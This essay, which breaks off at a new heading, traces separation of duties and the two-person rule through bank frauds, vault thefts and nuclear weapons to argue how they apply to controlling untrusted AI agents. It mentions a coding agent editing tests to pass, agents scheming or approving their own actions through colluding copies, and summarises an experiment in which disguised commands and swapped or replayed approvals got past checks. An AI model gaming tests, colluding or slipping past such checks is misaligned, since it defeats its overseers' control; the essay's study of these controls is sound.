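# Separation of duties and two-person rules as precedents for checking untrusted AI agents

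## What it means to check an agent whose loyalty cannot be verified

Separation of duties and the two-person rule are ways of organising work so that no party can do serious harm alone. Banks use them for payments and vaults, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and companies for their accounts and computer systems. They might also be used to control AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending payments.

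Employers have long had to give workers access to things they could steal or break. A cashier must be able to open the till to give change, but the same access lets her steal the takings. Her employer cannot directly measure her loyalty, and a cashier who plans to steal once the till is full behaves like an honest one until then.

The more access an agent has, the more is at stake. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice written for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the case of Terry Childs, who in 2008 was the only person holding the keys to San Francisco's municipal computer network. Childs refused to hand them over, even in jail, and eventually gave them directly to the mayor.

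### The terms

An insider here is a person or AI system with legitimate access who could use it against the organisation that granted it. A payroll clerk who could add an invented employee and collect his wages is an insider even if she never does so. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider more narrowly, as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. They add that the definition works for AI systems if "person" is replaced with "entity". The wider definition is more useful here because an organisation has to arrange its checks before it knows who intends to misuse their access.

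A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, possibly while appearing to comply. As a small example, a coding agent asked to fix a failing program might instead edit the test so that the program seems to pass.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one party can carry it through and conceal it alone. In a small firm, one person enters a supplier's invoice and another releases the money, so a false invoice has to get past somebody who did not write it. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a single act or be present at it, as when two bank officials must sign a large cashier's cheque. People use the terms loosely, and Pedersen notes that bankers say "segregation of duties" for what other trades call two-person control. The difference still matters in practice, because the invoice clerk and the payer handle different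 steps, often days apart, while the two officials sign the same cheque.

The checker is whoever must approve, witness or verify what the first party does. In an audit, someone who did not perform the act examines the records or results afterward. A shop owner who counts the till against the day's receipts is doing a small audit.

Collusion means that people who should check one another work together to defeat the check. For example, the invoice clerk and the payer might invent a supplier and split the money. Coercion can defeat the check without any agreement between them. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee told a gang of robbers who they were, the gang poured a flammable liquid over both men, and the guards gave in. The robbers left with three tons of gold. Splitting the combination would have stopped either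 guard from robbing the vault alone, but it did not stop outsiders who could threaten both.

### Two locks, two keys and the fear of being sued

The political version of the idea is ancient. Pedersen begins with James Madison's 1788 defence of setting the branches of government against one another, then goes back to the Roman Republic, whose citizens elected two chief magistrates instead of one ruler. The record is thinner for guarding property. Pedersen found what looks like equipment for a two-person rule on an English train in 1855, although security writers often trace the rule to the Cold War.

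The South Eastern Railway carried gold from London to Folkestone, for shipment to France, in iron safes with two locks that took different keys. Pedersen reads this as two-person control because the company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone, so that nobody could open a safe on the way. He also repeats an 1859 account in which a London agent, a Folkestone agent and the ship's captain each had both keys. These accounts conflict, and the trial testimony in The Times' *The Bullion Robbery on the South–Eastern Railway* (1857) fits the 1859 account better. Edward Agar, the thief who turned witness, said he had watched a clerk at Folkestone lock a safe with one key while what he took to be its second key hung from the same label. He said the clerk then put both keys in the cash till.

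Agar worked with William Pierce, a former railway employee, and two insiders. William Tester was a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office, and James Burgess was a guard with thirteen years' service. When the railway had the locks altered, Tester handled the correspondence with the locksmiths. He carried new keys to a beer shop near London Bridge, where Agar took one upstairs on the pretence of washing his hands and pressed it into wax.

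To find out where the Folkestone office kept the other key, Agar had a box of gold coins sent to himself under a false name and watched a clerk fetch the key from a cupboard. On a later visit, he and Pierce waited until both clerks had left the office, and Pierce went in. He brought the key out to Agar for a second impression, then put it back. Agar then rode with Burgess seven or eight times to try his copies in the lock until they turned.

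On the night of 15 May 1855 Burgess hid Agar under an apron in the guard's van. Agar opened the safes, took about £12,000 worth of gold from the boxes, replaced it with lead shot and resealed them. Officials at Boulogne found one box 40 pounds lighter than it had been in London and the other two slightly heavier. The weights in Paris matched those at Boulogne, so the theft must have happened earlier in the journey, but the weighing could establish nothing more. The railway insisted that the robbery had happened in France, according to the Science Museum Group's *Bullion box containing lead shot*, while the French authorities were sure that it had happened in England. The thieves' names came out only when Agar talked, after he had gone to prison over a forged cheque and Pierce had stopped supporting the mother of Agar's child.

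The railway's two locks did not ensure that it took two people to open the safe. The thieves got at the second key in an unattended cupboard, without the keyholder's consent, and the guard, the one employee who might have raised the alarm, was part of the plot. The staff may not even have used both locks. The prosecutor said only that the gang thought both "might be used", and he described Agar opening the safe with "his false key", in the singular. If the staff locked up that night as Agar had seen them do it at Folkestone, a single copied key was enough. The railway responded by building special bullion vans, which at least kept the gold away from the guard.

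American safe-deposit companies had a similar gap between the locks they owned and the people they required to open them, and one company lost a lawsuit over it. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described the facts in its January 1878 opinion in *Safe Deposit Co. v. Pollock*. Pollock rented a small safe inside the company's vault and alone held its keys. Four government bonds with a face value of $3,000 disappeared from it. Nobody had forced the vault or tampered with the lock, so somebody had used a key. A thief would have needed two keys to reach the bonds outside business hours, but only one during business hours.

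The judges held that the way the bonds were lost was itself evidence of carelessness, though they did not find that an employee had taken them. They also held that the company had to explain the loss because it had promised a constant watch and protection against dishonest staff. The jury had not accepted its explanation, and the judgment for Pollock stood. A company in that position has reason to want a second person in the vault even if it trusts every clerk, because a witness can later testify that nothing improper took place.

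The safe-deposit trade was slow to draw this conclusion. Pedersen points to an 1895 survey of safe-deposit law in the *Harvard Law Review*, which praised the vaults' defences against thieves from "without" but did not discuss thieves within. He found the advice he was looking for in a report presented to the American Bankers' Association in September 1904. The report complained that attendants often took boxes out and put them back "handling both keys", at times with the customer out of sight. It recommended that two people be present when the vault was opened and closed, and that the hour on a time-lock not depend solely on the person who wound it. It also recommended that an open vault always have an attendant, that the company keep no key to a rented box, and that the renter see the box go back into its place.

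Pedersen calls this the oldest foundational document he found. The bankers worried about theft mainly because customers might allege it. They had just worked through who must prove what when a customer says his valuables are gone, and they urged "every practical means of protecting a company from such claims".

In *National Safe Deposit Co. v. Stead* (1914), a deposit company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it did not control its customers' boxes. Illinois law required such companies to keep a dead customer's box shut for at least ten days and to hold back enough of the contents to cover inheritance tax. The company objected that each of the 13,291 boxes it had built opened only with two keys or two combinations, one held by the renter and the other by the company's agents, so that access took a "joint act". Justice Lamar held that the company had enough control for the state to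 impose the duty, because the renter could not open the box without the company's master key and the company was already liable if it negligently let the wrong person in.

Pedersen infers from the pleadings that two-key boxes were standard in the industry by then. The inference is reasonable, but it rests only on one company's description of itself, in a case that ended without a trial of the facts. The ruling on control is firmer evidence that a party whose consent is necessary can be held responsible for giving it. Liability has also remained a reason to require two keys. Towle (2012), an executive at a company that insures banks, warned in *Why Do You Have Safe Deposit Box Procedures?* that box systems which do not require two keys "often cannot be insured".

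### From vaults to computers

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the two-key box into computer security. Their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, includes separation of privilege among its design principles for protecting stored information. Under this principle, a protection mechanism should, where feasible, need two keys to unlock it (the passage is reproduced in the essay *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*). Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this mattered for computers.

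"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes a mechanism that needs two keys to unlock. Once it is locked, the keys can be kept in different places, with a different person, organisation or program responsible for each. From then on, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people both give the correct command.

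Saltzer and Schroeder say only that the keys can be separated. A second lock makes it possible to involve a second party, but someone still has to separate the keys, and the South Eastern Railway fell short at this step. Their concern also went beyond treachery, since a keyholder who makes a mistake or is fooled by a stranger is as dangerous to a one-key system as one who betrays it. They also allowed that a program might be responsible for a key, so a pair could consist of one human and one program.

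### The argument to test

A developer who deploys an AI agent is in the position of the cashier's employer, because the agent may be misaligned without anyone knowing. RUSI's commentators report that researchers have found some models capable of "scheming", which they describe as deceptively pursuing illegitimate goals while hiding true capabilities and objectives. An agent's good behaviour so far is therefore weak evidence that it will continue to behave well.

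A developer can require a human's approval before an agent takes certain actions, such as sending a large payment or deleting a company's backups. If the agent is loyal, the developer spends some time and wages on the check. If the agent is misaligned, the human may stop it from doing something it would have done alone. The developer gets this protection without first having to find out whether the agent is loyal. The human need not be perfectly trustworthy either, as long as the human and the agent do not both fail on the same action.

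Suppose an agent attempts a given harmful act with probability *p*, and a human reviewer approves the attempt with probability *q*. Without the check, the probability of harm is *p* if every attempt succeeds. With the check, it is *p* × *q*, provided that the agent has no other route to the same result and the check does not change how often it tries. If *p* were 1 in 100 and *q* 1 in 10, the check would reduce the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

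Those figures are only illustrative. *q* is the chance that the human reviewer approves an action when the agent is attempting harm. It is easily confused with the rate at which reviewers miss honest mistakes, which an organisation may already know, but the two may differ greatly. If *q* is 1, the reviewer approves every harmful action and the review adds no protection.

For *q* to be low, four conditions have to hold:

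1. Independence. Whatever leads the agent to attempt the act must not also make the human more likely to let it pass.
2. No collusion. The human and the agent must not come to act together against the organisation.
3. Ability to judge. The human must have the knowledge, the information and the time to tell a harmful act from a harmless one.
4. Power to refuse. The act must be impossible without the human's consent, and the human must be free to withhold it.

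## Deciding which actions to divide and how to divide them

An organisation cannot assign a second person to everything its staff do, so it has to choose which tasks to split and where to split them. The standard rule in accounting is that one person authorises a transaction, another carries it out, another records it, and another holds the money or goods. Two of these duties are incompatible if someone responsible for both could commit a fraud and hide it.

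The ability to hide a theft matters as much as the ability to commit one. A treasurer with the login to her company's bank account can send herself money at any time, but she is usually deterred by knowing that a bookkeeper will see the payment a few weeks later and ask what it was for.

### One payment and four people

Suppose a printing firm owes a paper mill £8,000. The production manager checks that the paper arrived and authorises the payment. A payments clerk looks up the mill's account number and prepares the transfer. The treasurer, the only person who can move money out of the bank account, compares the transfer with the manager's approval and releases it. The bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger and, at the end of the month, compares the ledger with the bank statement.

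If the firm saves a salary by merging two of these jobs, it opens the way to a particular fraud:

| Duties in one hand | What that person could do | Why the others would not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and carry out | Approve an invoice from an invented supplier and prepare a transfer to its account | The treasurer and the bookkeeper both find an approval that matches the transfer |
| Authorise and record | Approve a friend's invoice for paper that never came, then write the paper off as spoiled | The transfer matches the approval, and the ledger explains where the paper went |
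| Authorise and hold | Send herself money and write an approval afterwards | The bookkeeper finds an approval for every payment on the statement |
| Carry out and record | Put his own account number on the mill's transfer and enter it as paid to the mill | The treasurer sees the right name and amount, and the ledger agrees with the bank |
| Carry out and hold | Change the account number after the approval and release the money | The bookkeeper's paperwork still names the mill |
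| Record and hold | Send himself money and enter it as a payment to the mill | Nobody else compares the ledger with the bank |

Some of these frauds last only until the mill asks for its money, so the mill is in effect a fifth checker, one the firm doesn't pay. The fraud in the top row is harder to discover because an invented supplier never complains.

The rule works only if the four people make the comparisons their jobs require. Even then, any two who agree to cheat can do whatever one person with both jobs could do.

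### Barings: one man with both jobs

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures office of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. He both traded and ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades. The official British inquiry was the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised it for Parliament the day it came out (Hansard, 1995).

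Barings had authorised Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which involved little risk. He instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and hid his losses in account 88888. Leeson had opened the account in July 1992 to report trading errors by inexperienced staff, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*, an article for Singapore's national library. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that he could also alter the number and details of the trades his superiors saw, because he controlled the back office.

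The hidden loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827 million when Barings collapsed in February 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing the remaining positions. Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million.

Barings knew that Leeson held both jobs. Its internal auditors examined the Singapore office in the summer of 1994 and recommended that he give up the back office. Kong writes that the bank kept him in both roles because of his experience and the profits he had generated. Those profits looked good only because the losses were hidden, so the fraud helped him keep both roles, which allowed it to continue.

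There is some evidence that a separate back office would have caught Leeson. On 23 February 1995, a settlements clerk on secondment from London spotted a discrepancy and asked him about it. Leeson left the office and fled the country that night, and the next day staff found account 88888. But the losses were enormous by then, and easier to see than they would have been in 1992. A senior auditor had also found a discrepancy in January, and Leeson had explained it away with a doctored payment statement.

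Splitting Leeson's two jobs would also have left his requests for money unchecked. The London office supplied most of the money that covered the losses, and staff there released it without checking his requests against his trades. Managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, who had put up only about £31 million as security.

### Société Générale: two jobs on paper

Société Générale, a French bank, had separated the duties that Barings merged, but it still lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 on trades by one man, Jérôme Kerviel.

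*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, reconstructs Kerviel's method. He took a large unauthorised bet on a share index, then entered an invented trade in the opposite direction, so that the two seemed to cancel out and the bank's risk looked small. He often gave the invented trade a start date well in the future, because the bank did not confirm such trades with the other party until a few days before they began. Before the bank sought confirmation, he cancelled the trade and entered a new one. The inspectors counted 947 invented trades of this kind.

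By 18 January 2008 his real position had reached €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing it, and €1.5 billion of concealed profit from 2007 reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

Trading assistants recorded Kerviel's trades and made the first checks on them. They reported to the operations division instead of to the traders' managers, but in a decision published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), the French banking regulator found that in practice they lacked the necessary independence from the traders. It also found that traders on Kerviel's desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades in the software. A project to remove their ability to enter trades was not due to reach that desk until later in 2008. The regulator fined the bank €4 million.

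Kerviel also knew how the controls worked. According to the bank's account in the French finance minister's report, Vie publique's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), he had worked in the middle office, which monitors risks and checks trades, though people often say he came from the back office. He therefore knew what to avoid, but this knowledge would have helped him much less if he had been unable to delete a trade before it was checked.

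Some of the checks on Kerviel relied on Kerviel himself. In July 2007 the middle office asked his assistant about a mismatch in the accounts. The assistant asked Kerviel, then passed on his explanation unchanged. Earlier that year, while the desk had no manager, Kerviel validated the March earnings of his own main portfolio. The inspectors found signs that the assistant had knowingly helped him, but they could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and they left the matter to the courts.

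Société Générale's inspectors found that control staff nearly always carried out the checks that their procedures required, but those procedures included no check on cancelled or altered trades. When a check turned up an anomaly, the trader Jérôme Kerviel could cancel or change the trade, and the staff would treat the anomaly as resolved. Mediapart reported that a French court of appeal later reduced the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million and blamed the bank's flawed controls for letting the loss grow so large.

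Barings gave one man two jobs that Société Générale split between two people, but Société Générale's software let one of them do much of the other's work.

### Writing the division into software

Computer scientists had already worked out how software could hold such a line. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses mainly need to keep their records correct. Their model, now known as Clark–Wilson, can be followed using the £8,000 payment:

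1. The firm lists the data that must stay correct, such as the ledger, the supplier file and the bank balance. Clark and Wilson call these constrained data items.
2. It writes programs that test whether the data are in order, for example by comparing the ledger with the bank balance.
3. It lets people change the data only through approved programs, each of which leaves the data in order. A payment program, for instance, reduces the bank balance and the debt to the mill by the same amount.
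4. It draws up a list of who may run which program on which data. Somebody must certify that this list keeps incompatible duties apart.
5. The system identifies each user and refuses anything that is not on the list.
6. Each program writes enough to a log for someone to reconstruct what happened, and nobody can erase earlier entries.
7. A program that takes in outside information, such as a typed invoice, must turn it into valid data or reject it.
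8. Whoever certifies a program may not run it, and only that certifier may change the list of who can.

Société Générale went wrong at the list in step 4. Clark–Wilson would have required someone to write down that a trader could delete trades, and someone to certify that this was safe. The model is still limited, because Kerviel's invented trades were correctly filled in and no program could tell from the form alone that they did not exist. A person without a stake in the trade has to check with the other party.

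Static separation bars anyone who may prepare payments from ever approving one, while dynamic separation lets the same person do both, but not for the same payment. A firm with only two office workers can use dynamic separation by letting each approve what the other prepared. The software must then record who handled each payment. If it checks only the user's current role, someone can prepare a payment as a clerk and later approve it as a manager. The Clark–Wilson list suits static separation best, because the list stays the same from one payment to the next.

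Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. It requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to separate, and then to set people's system access to match. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, but advises that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. It also advises looking across all of an organisation's systems, since one person may hold two incompatible duties in different systems. Société Générale had documented much of the separation it needed, but its traders' system access did not match what it had documented.

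### Choosing what to divide

Dividing an action always requires extra wages and time. In the introductory calculation, *p* is the chance that an agent attempts a harmful act and *q* is the chance that the reviewer approves the attempt. If a successful attempt causes a loss of *L*, the review saves *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* on average and is worthwhile when that exceeds its cost.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 in 10, reviewing a £1 million payment saves £90 on average, so it is worth spending £5 of a colleague's time. Reviewing a £500 payment saves less than five pence. Nobody knows *p* for an AI agent that may be misaligned, so the calculation cannot settle a real case, but it helps to show why some features of an action matter more than others.

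*L* is the loss that remains after the organisation has repaired what it can, so it is higher for irreversible actions. A mistaken entry in a draft budget takes a few minutes to correct, whereas a payment to a foreign account is lost in full once someone has emptied the account.

The size of the possible loss matters, but an organisation has to measure it correctly. If payments above £10,000 need a second signature, an insider can send four payments of £9,000, so the limit should apply to the total of the payments. Société Générale made a related mistake. The Commission bancaire found that the limits on Kerviel's desk applied to net positions, after opposite trades had cancelled out, and that there was no limit on gross positions. An invented opposite trade could therefore make a position of billions look close to zero.

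A loss that someone can conceal also has time to grow. Barings lost nothing on the day account 88888 was opened, but the losses concealed there eventually reached £827 million. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister, whose report The Independent quoted, thought that Barings could probably have averted collapse until February 1995. At the end of January, the losses were still only a quarter of the final sum. An organisation should therefore consider dividing acts that move no money, such as cancelling a trade, deleting a log or opening an account for errors. These are easy to overlook in a search for dangerous acts because they look routine on their own.

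Waiting for a second party's approval causes delay, which is a reason to leave some actions undivided. If a server is failing, an engineer should not have to wait for a colleague to wake up before restarting it. When an action is urgent and reversible, the organisation can let it proceed and have someone review it soon afterwards. How soon depends on how fast the damage can spread. A quarter of Barings' eventual gross losses came on a single day, so a monthly review would have been too slow. When an action is urgent and irreversible, the organisation has to agree in advance what one party may do alone.

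Both banks also misjudged where the risk was. Barings thought Leeson's trading was close to riskless. Kerviel's managers believed that his products carried the lowest operational risk on the desk, and his bank sent most of its extra control staff to activities it considered more complex. The banks judged the jobs as described, but it is safer to consider what a person could do with the access a job provides. For an AI agent that updates a website, that means considering everything its password gives it access to.

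### An experiment with an AI agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the accountants' rule of separating duties to a large language model agent that operates a Windows computer. The design treats the agent as the adversary, whether it is misaligned or an outsider has hijacked it with instructions hidden in something it reads.

The work passes through four roles. The agent acts as the planner and drafts an action. A policy gate compares the draft with a file of 17 rules and allows it, denies it, or refers it to a human. An executor runs only what has passed the gate, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log. The gate is ordinary fixed code, so no second AI model takes part in the decision.

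An approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and it works only once. Jing added both features after tests showed they were necessary. In an earlier version, an attacker could get a harmless file approved, swap its contents and run it, and two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. An attacker could also reuse an old approval. These attacks resemble altering a cheque after someone has signed it and cashing the same cheque twice.

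The test set has 313 cases. They include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 dangerous commands in disguise, for instance with a protected file's location written in an unusual way. Another 31 tamper with actions or approvals, and 32 break part of the checking system to see whether it then refuses to act. Jing ran eight versions of the system on these cases. The main results are for the 117 disguised commands that could have run at all:

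| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is an operating-system restriction that stops the agent from writing outside a given folder. It accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, and Jing acknowledges that crediting the four roles would be wrong. The sandbox also explains the refused tasks, because it blocked folders in which the gate permitted work.

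The 7.7% figure also needs some caution because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that properly tested it (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed, so the similar rates are weak support for it. The final version also has a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which is reported in the results but not in the abstract. That percentage fits 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases.

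For comparison, Jing told three AI models to require approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 of the cases. Disguised attacks passed 89.8% of the time with Claude Opus 5, 94.9% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. These rates depend on how Jing counted requests for confirmation. If a model or the gate asked for confirmation, Jing counted the action as having gone ahead, assuming that an agent working alone would answer its own question. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls, and a human might have said no to many of those requests.

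Until Jing fixed it, the log also lost 31% of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once. This is like a bookkeeper at the printing firm losing about a third of the receipts on busy days.

One researcher did all of this work on one computer, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. It is reasonable evidence that an organisation should not let an agent approve its own actions. Jing did not test whether one AI agent can check another.

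### When one model fills every role

Companies are nevertheless likely to use AI agents to approve other agents' work, since it is cheaper than hiring people. Jing cites an industry analysis in which the company Kovrr warns that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can do so "by routing through each other."

Suppose the printing firm accepts payment approvals from any agent with the manager role. A purchasing agent writes to one, explains why a payment is fine, and gets its approval. The log now shows two names. But if the approving agent simply accepted the explanation, or took instructions from the purchasing agent, only one party made the decision, and the purchasing agent has approved its own payment. Kerviel's assistant acted much like this approving agent when he passed on Kerviel's answer to the middle office.

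Some of what banks learned about dividing duties carries over well to AI agents, and some of it becomes easier to apply. A firm can give an agent a permission that covers only the release of one £8,000 payment to one paper mill and then expires, as Jing's single-use approvals do, whereas it could not hire a person for so narrow a job. Software agents also need no holiday cover, which makes static separation practical even for a tiny firm. The division can extend to the documents that agents rely on, so that an agent cannot rewrite the purchasing policy to allow a payment it would otherwise forbid. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which people hold separate viewer, editor and reviewer roles over a company's documents, and agents may use only the versions that have passed review.

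The precedent is weakest on the identity of the parties. A bank that gives two jobs to two employees gets people with different histories and interests, but a firm that gives them to two AI agents may get two copies of the same model. Software that checks only for two separate accounts would still count the rule as followed. Kerviel had to work in the middle office to learn what its staff looked for, whereas a copy of the reviewing model starts out with much of that knowledge. If the model is misaligned, the reviewer also has the same aims as the agent it reviews. Even different models may make the same errors.

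A firm can therefore divide its agents' permissions finely and still have only one party behind them all, unless it gives some of the roles to something other than the same model. Recording is the easiest role to hand over, because ordinary code can copy each action into a log without any judgement. Authorising is harder, because fixed rules can miss attacks. Jing's rules took little compute and the agent could not get around them by arguing, but without the sandbox they let through nearly a third of the disguised attacks. For irreversible acts that rules cannot describe well, the firm needs a human or a sufficiently different AI system to decide.

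## Making one act require two people

A firm can split a payment among four people because a payment has several steps and takes several days. Some acts can't be divided this way. A technician alone with a nuclear bomb, or an engineer who can copy an AI model with one command, could do the damage before anyone checked. For such acts, an organisation can require two people to take part at the same time. Nuclear forces have taken this idea further than anyone else.

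### How the nuclear rule began

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, an analyst at the American think tank RAND, finished a memorandum on the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. Wellerstein's catalogue entry *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"* (2018) mentions two of its proposals, which were to put locks on the weapons and to add sensors that would stop a warhead from firing outside the conditions of an authorised attack.

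In *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, Iklé recalled decades later that his study also recommended keeping two people in charge of critical controls at all times. Before 1957, he wrote, a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. He also wrote that General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force heard of the study and pushed its recommendations through. Iklé was describing his own influence from memory, so the credit is less certain than the date.

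Historians disagree about when the two-man rule began. Reiter, in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, places it in the late 1950s and the coded locks in 1962. Pedersen found no evidence of the rule before President Kennedy's memorandum of 6 June 1962, but that memorandum dealt with the locks, and the rule was older. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation, which ran the Sandia weapons laboratory, lists the "two-man rule" among procedures already developed and explains it as allowing no single individual access to a weapon. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained the report's release, says the report recommended the rule, but the passage's wording fits an existing rule better, which supports Reiter's date.

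Sandia's engineers discussed the rule mainly as a protection against mistakes, and warned that the same procedures might work less well against someone who wanted the weapon to explode. In 1962 Jerome Wiesner, who chaired Kennedy's science advisory committee, wanted the locks to guard against a wider set of dangers. According to Pedersen, these were a lone "psychotic", unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and a group or foreign power that seized a weapon by force. The locks also had to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control. Requiring a second person helps against someone acting alone, but much less against a whole unit that decides to fire.

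### What the second person must be able to do

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (1993) sets out the rule in detail. Its purpose is to make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each unit must mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people have to be present during a task. Each of the two must:

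- hold a certificate from the programme that vets people for nuclear work
- know the safety and security requirements of the task
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly
- have completed the training
- have an assignment to that task

The third condition is the most demanding, because each person must know enough about the work to recognize an error. A clerk who knows nothing about missiles could watch a technician connect the wrong cable without noticing. The US Department of Energy's equivalent order, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, adds that each person must be in a position to detect the error, so an expert who cannot see the work does not count. Pedersen noticed that a 1979 report for the Navy required two people without the third condition, and concluded that watching a colleague was no longer enough. But the documents he compared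 came from different services, which may simply have had different standards.

Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, a violation occurs when a lone individual in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon. A technician who spends ten minutes alone beside an open warhead must be reported even if he touches nothing. A momentary gap does not count if it gave him no chance to tamper with or damage the weapon, and two team members may briefly lose sight of each other where constant watching is unsafe or physically impossible. Because the standard depends on opportunity, inspectors can apply it without knowing what anyone intended. A company could similarly record every occasion on which an AI agent could have acted alone.

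Several smaller provisions stop units from meeting the rule on paper only. The guard who controls entry to a zone cannot serve as the second person for someone inside it. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team, and an unqualified visitor needs a full two-person team as escort. The people who store the tamper-evident seals must not install them, which is separation of duties within a two-person rule. Each team member must act at once to stop a wrong procedure. Units may depart from the rule where the weapon's own safety rules allow it, or in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon. Practising a war plan does not count as an emergency.

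### Rules people obey and locks they cannot ignore

These measures depend on people following the rules. Pedersen calls this human enforcement and distinguishes it from engineered enforcement, in which equipment makes it hard or impossible for one person to proceed. A "no lone zone" sign is human enforcement, since anyone can walk past it.

Launch keys are the best-known engineered version of the two-person rule. In American missile silos, two people must turn two keys within a short time of each other, and Wellerstein (2018) explains in *Two-man rule* that the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. The National Security Archive describes a similar control on bombers, a cockpit switch that required a second crew member to affirm the intent to release a bomb. Engineers had thought bombs were too easy to arm.

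A code can also be divided between two people. Pedersen quotes a 1973 Sandia report on how crews changed the combination of a weapon's lock. One man set half of the new code and another set the other half, so neither learned the whole code.

Two people who conspire can still operate any of these devices. A coded lock on the weapon can stop them too. The American version, called a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming the weapon without an authorised code. If the guards do not have the code, someone elsewhere must agree to provide it, so the guards cannot arm the bomb on their own even if they all conspire, and neither can thieves who steal it.

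The Navy did not use this lock on its submarines, at least until 1987, when the Brookings Institution published the study that Pedersen cites. It relied instead on the number of people a launch involved. The crew heard an announcement that a launch order had come in, and two teams of officers, none of them the captain, a weapons officer or the navigator, verified the order. Crew members with no other part in the launch then handed over the keys.

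A lock also needs an owner who wants it to work. In the LessWrong post *how likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, a former officer in charge of Minuteman missiles said that the Strategic Air Command left its locks on a setting that every crew knew. He said the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying a wartime order. This is one man's account, but his explanation is plausible. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes a "usability paradox" in which an enemy must believe that the weapons can be fired quickly, yet no individual or fault should be able to fire them without authority. Companies face a milder form of this problem when staff find approvals slow and ask for a standing exemption.

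*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a Sandia paper by Weaver, reports that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authority, although there have been numerous accidents and close calls. This record is only weak evidence that the two-person rule works, because locks, sensors and vetting were in use during the same years, and it is not known how many insiders ever tried to set off a weapon without authority. Some of the closest calls did not involve a disloyal person. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, two bombs fell out. One of them went through most of its arming sequence, and a switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion.

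### The president needs no second consent

The launch crew's two keys govern how an order is carried out, but the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that no other official has a formal veto, although many people wrongly believe that the secretary of defense must agree. A procedure that Truman approved in 1952 passed the order through the secretary, but only as a link in the chain of command.

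This arrangement started as a restraint on the armed forces. Truman had given no written approval for the atomic attacks on Japan. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall told the head of the bomb project that the next weapon was not to be used without the president's express authority. Truman distrusted the military's eagerness to use the bomb and did not want it to make the decision. The National Security Council made the requirement for presidential authority formal policy in September 1948.

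Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. They soon weakened this to a duty to consult, and a new arrangement in 1948 cancelled the agreement.

The two-person rule therefore protects the president's authority from disobedient subordinates, but it does not protect anyone from a bad decision by the president. A company could leave the same gap if an AI agent chose which servers to erase and two employees confirmed that the request came from that agent, but nobody checked whether those servers should be erased.

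### Any two of three

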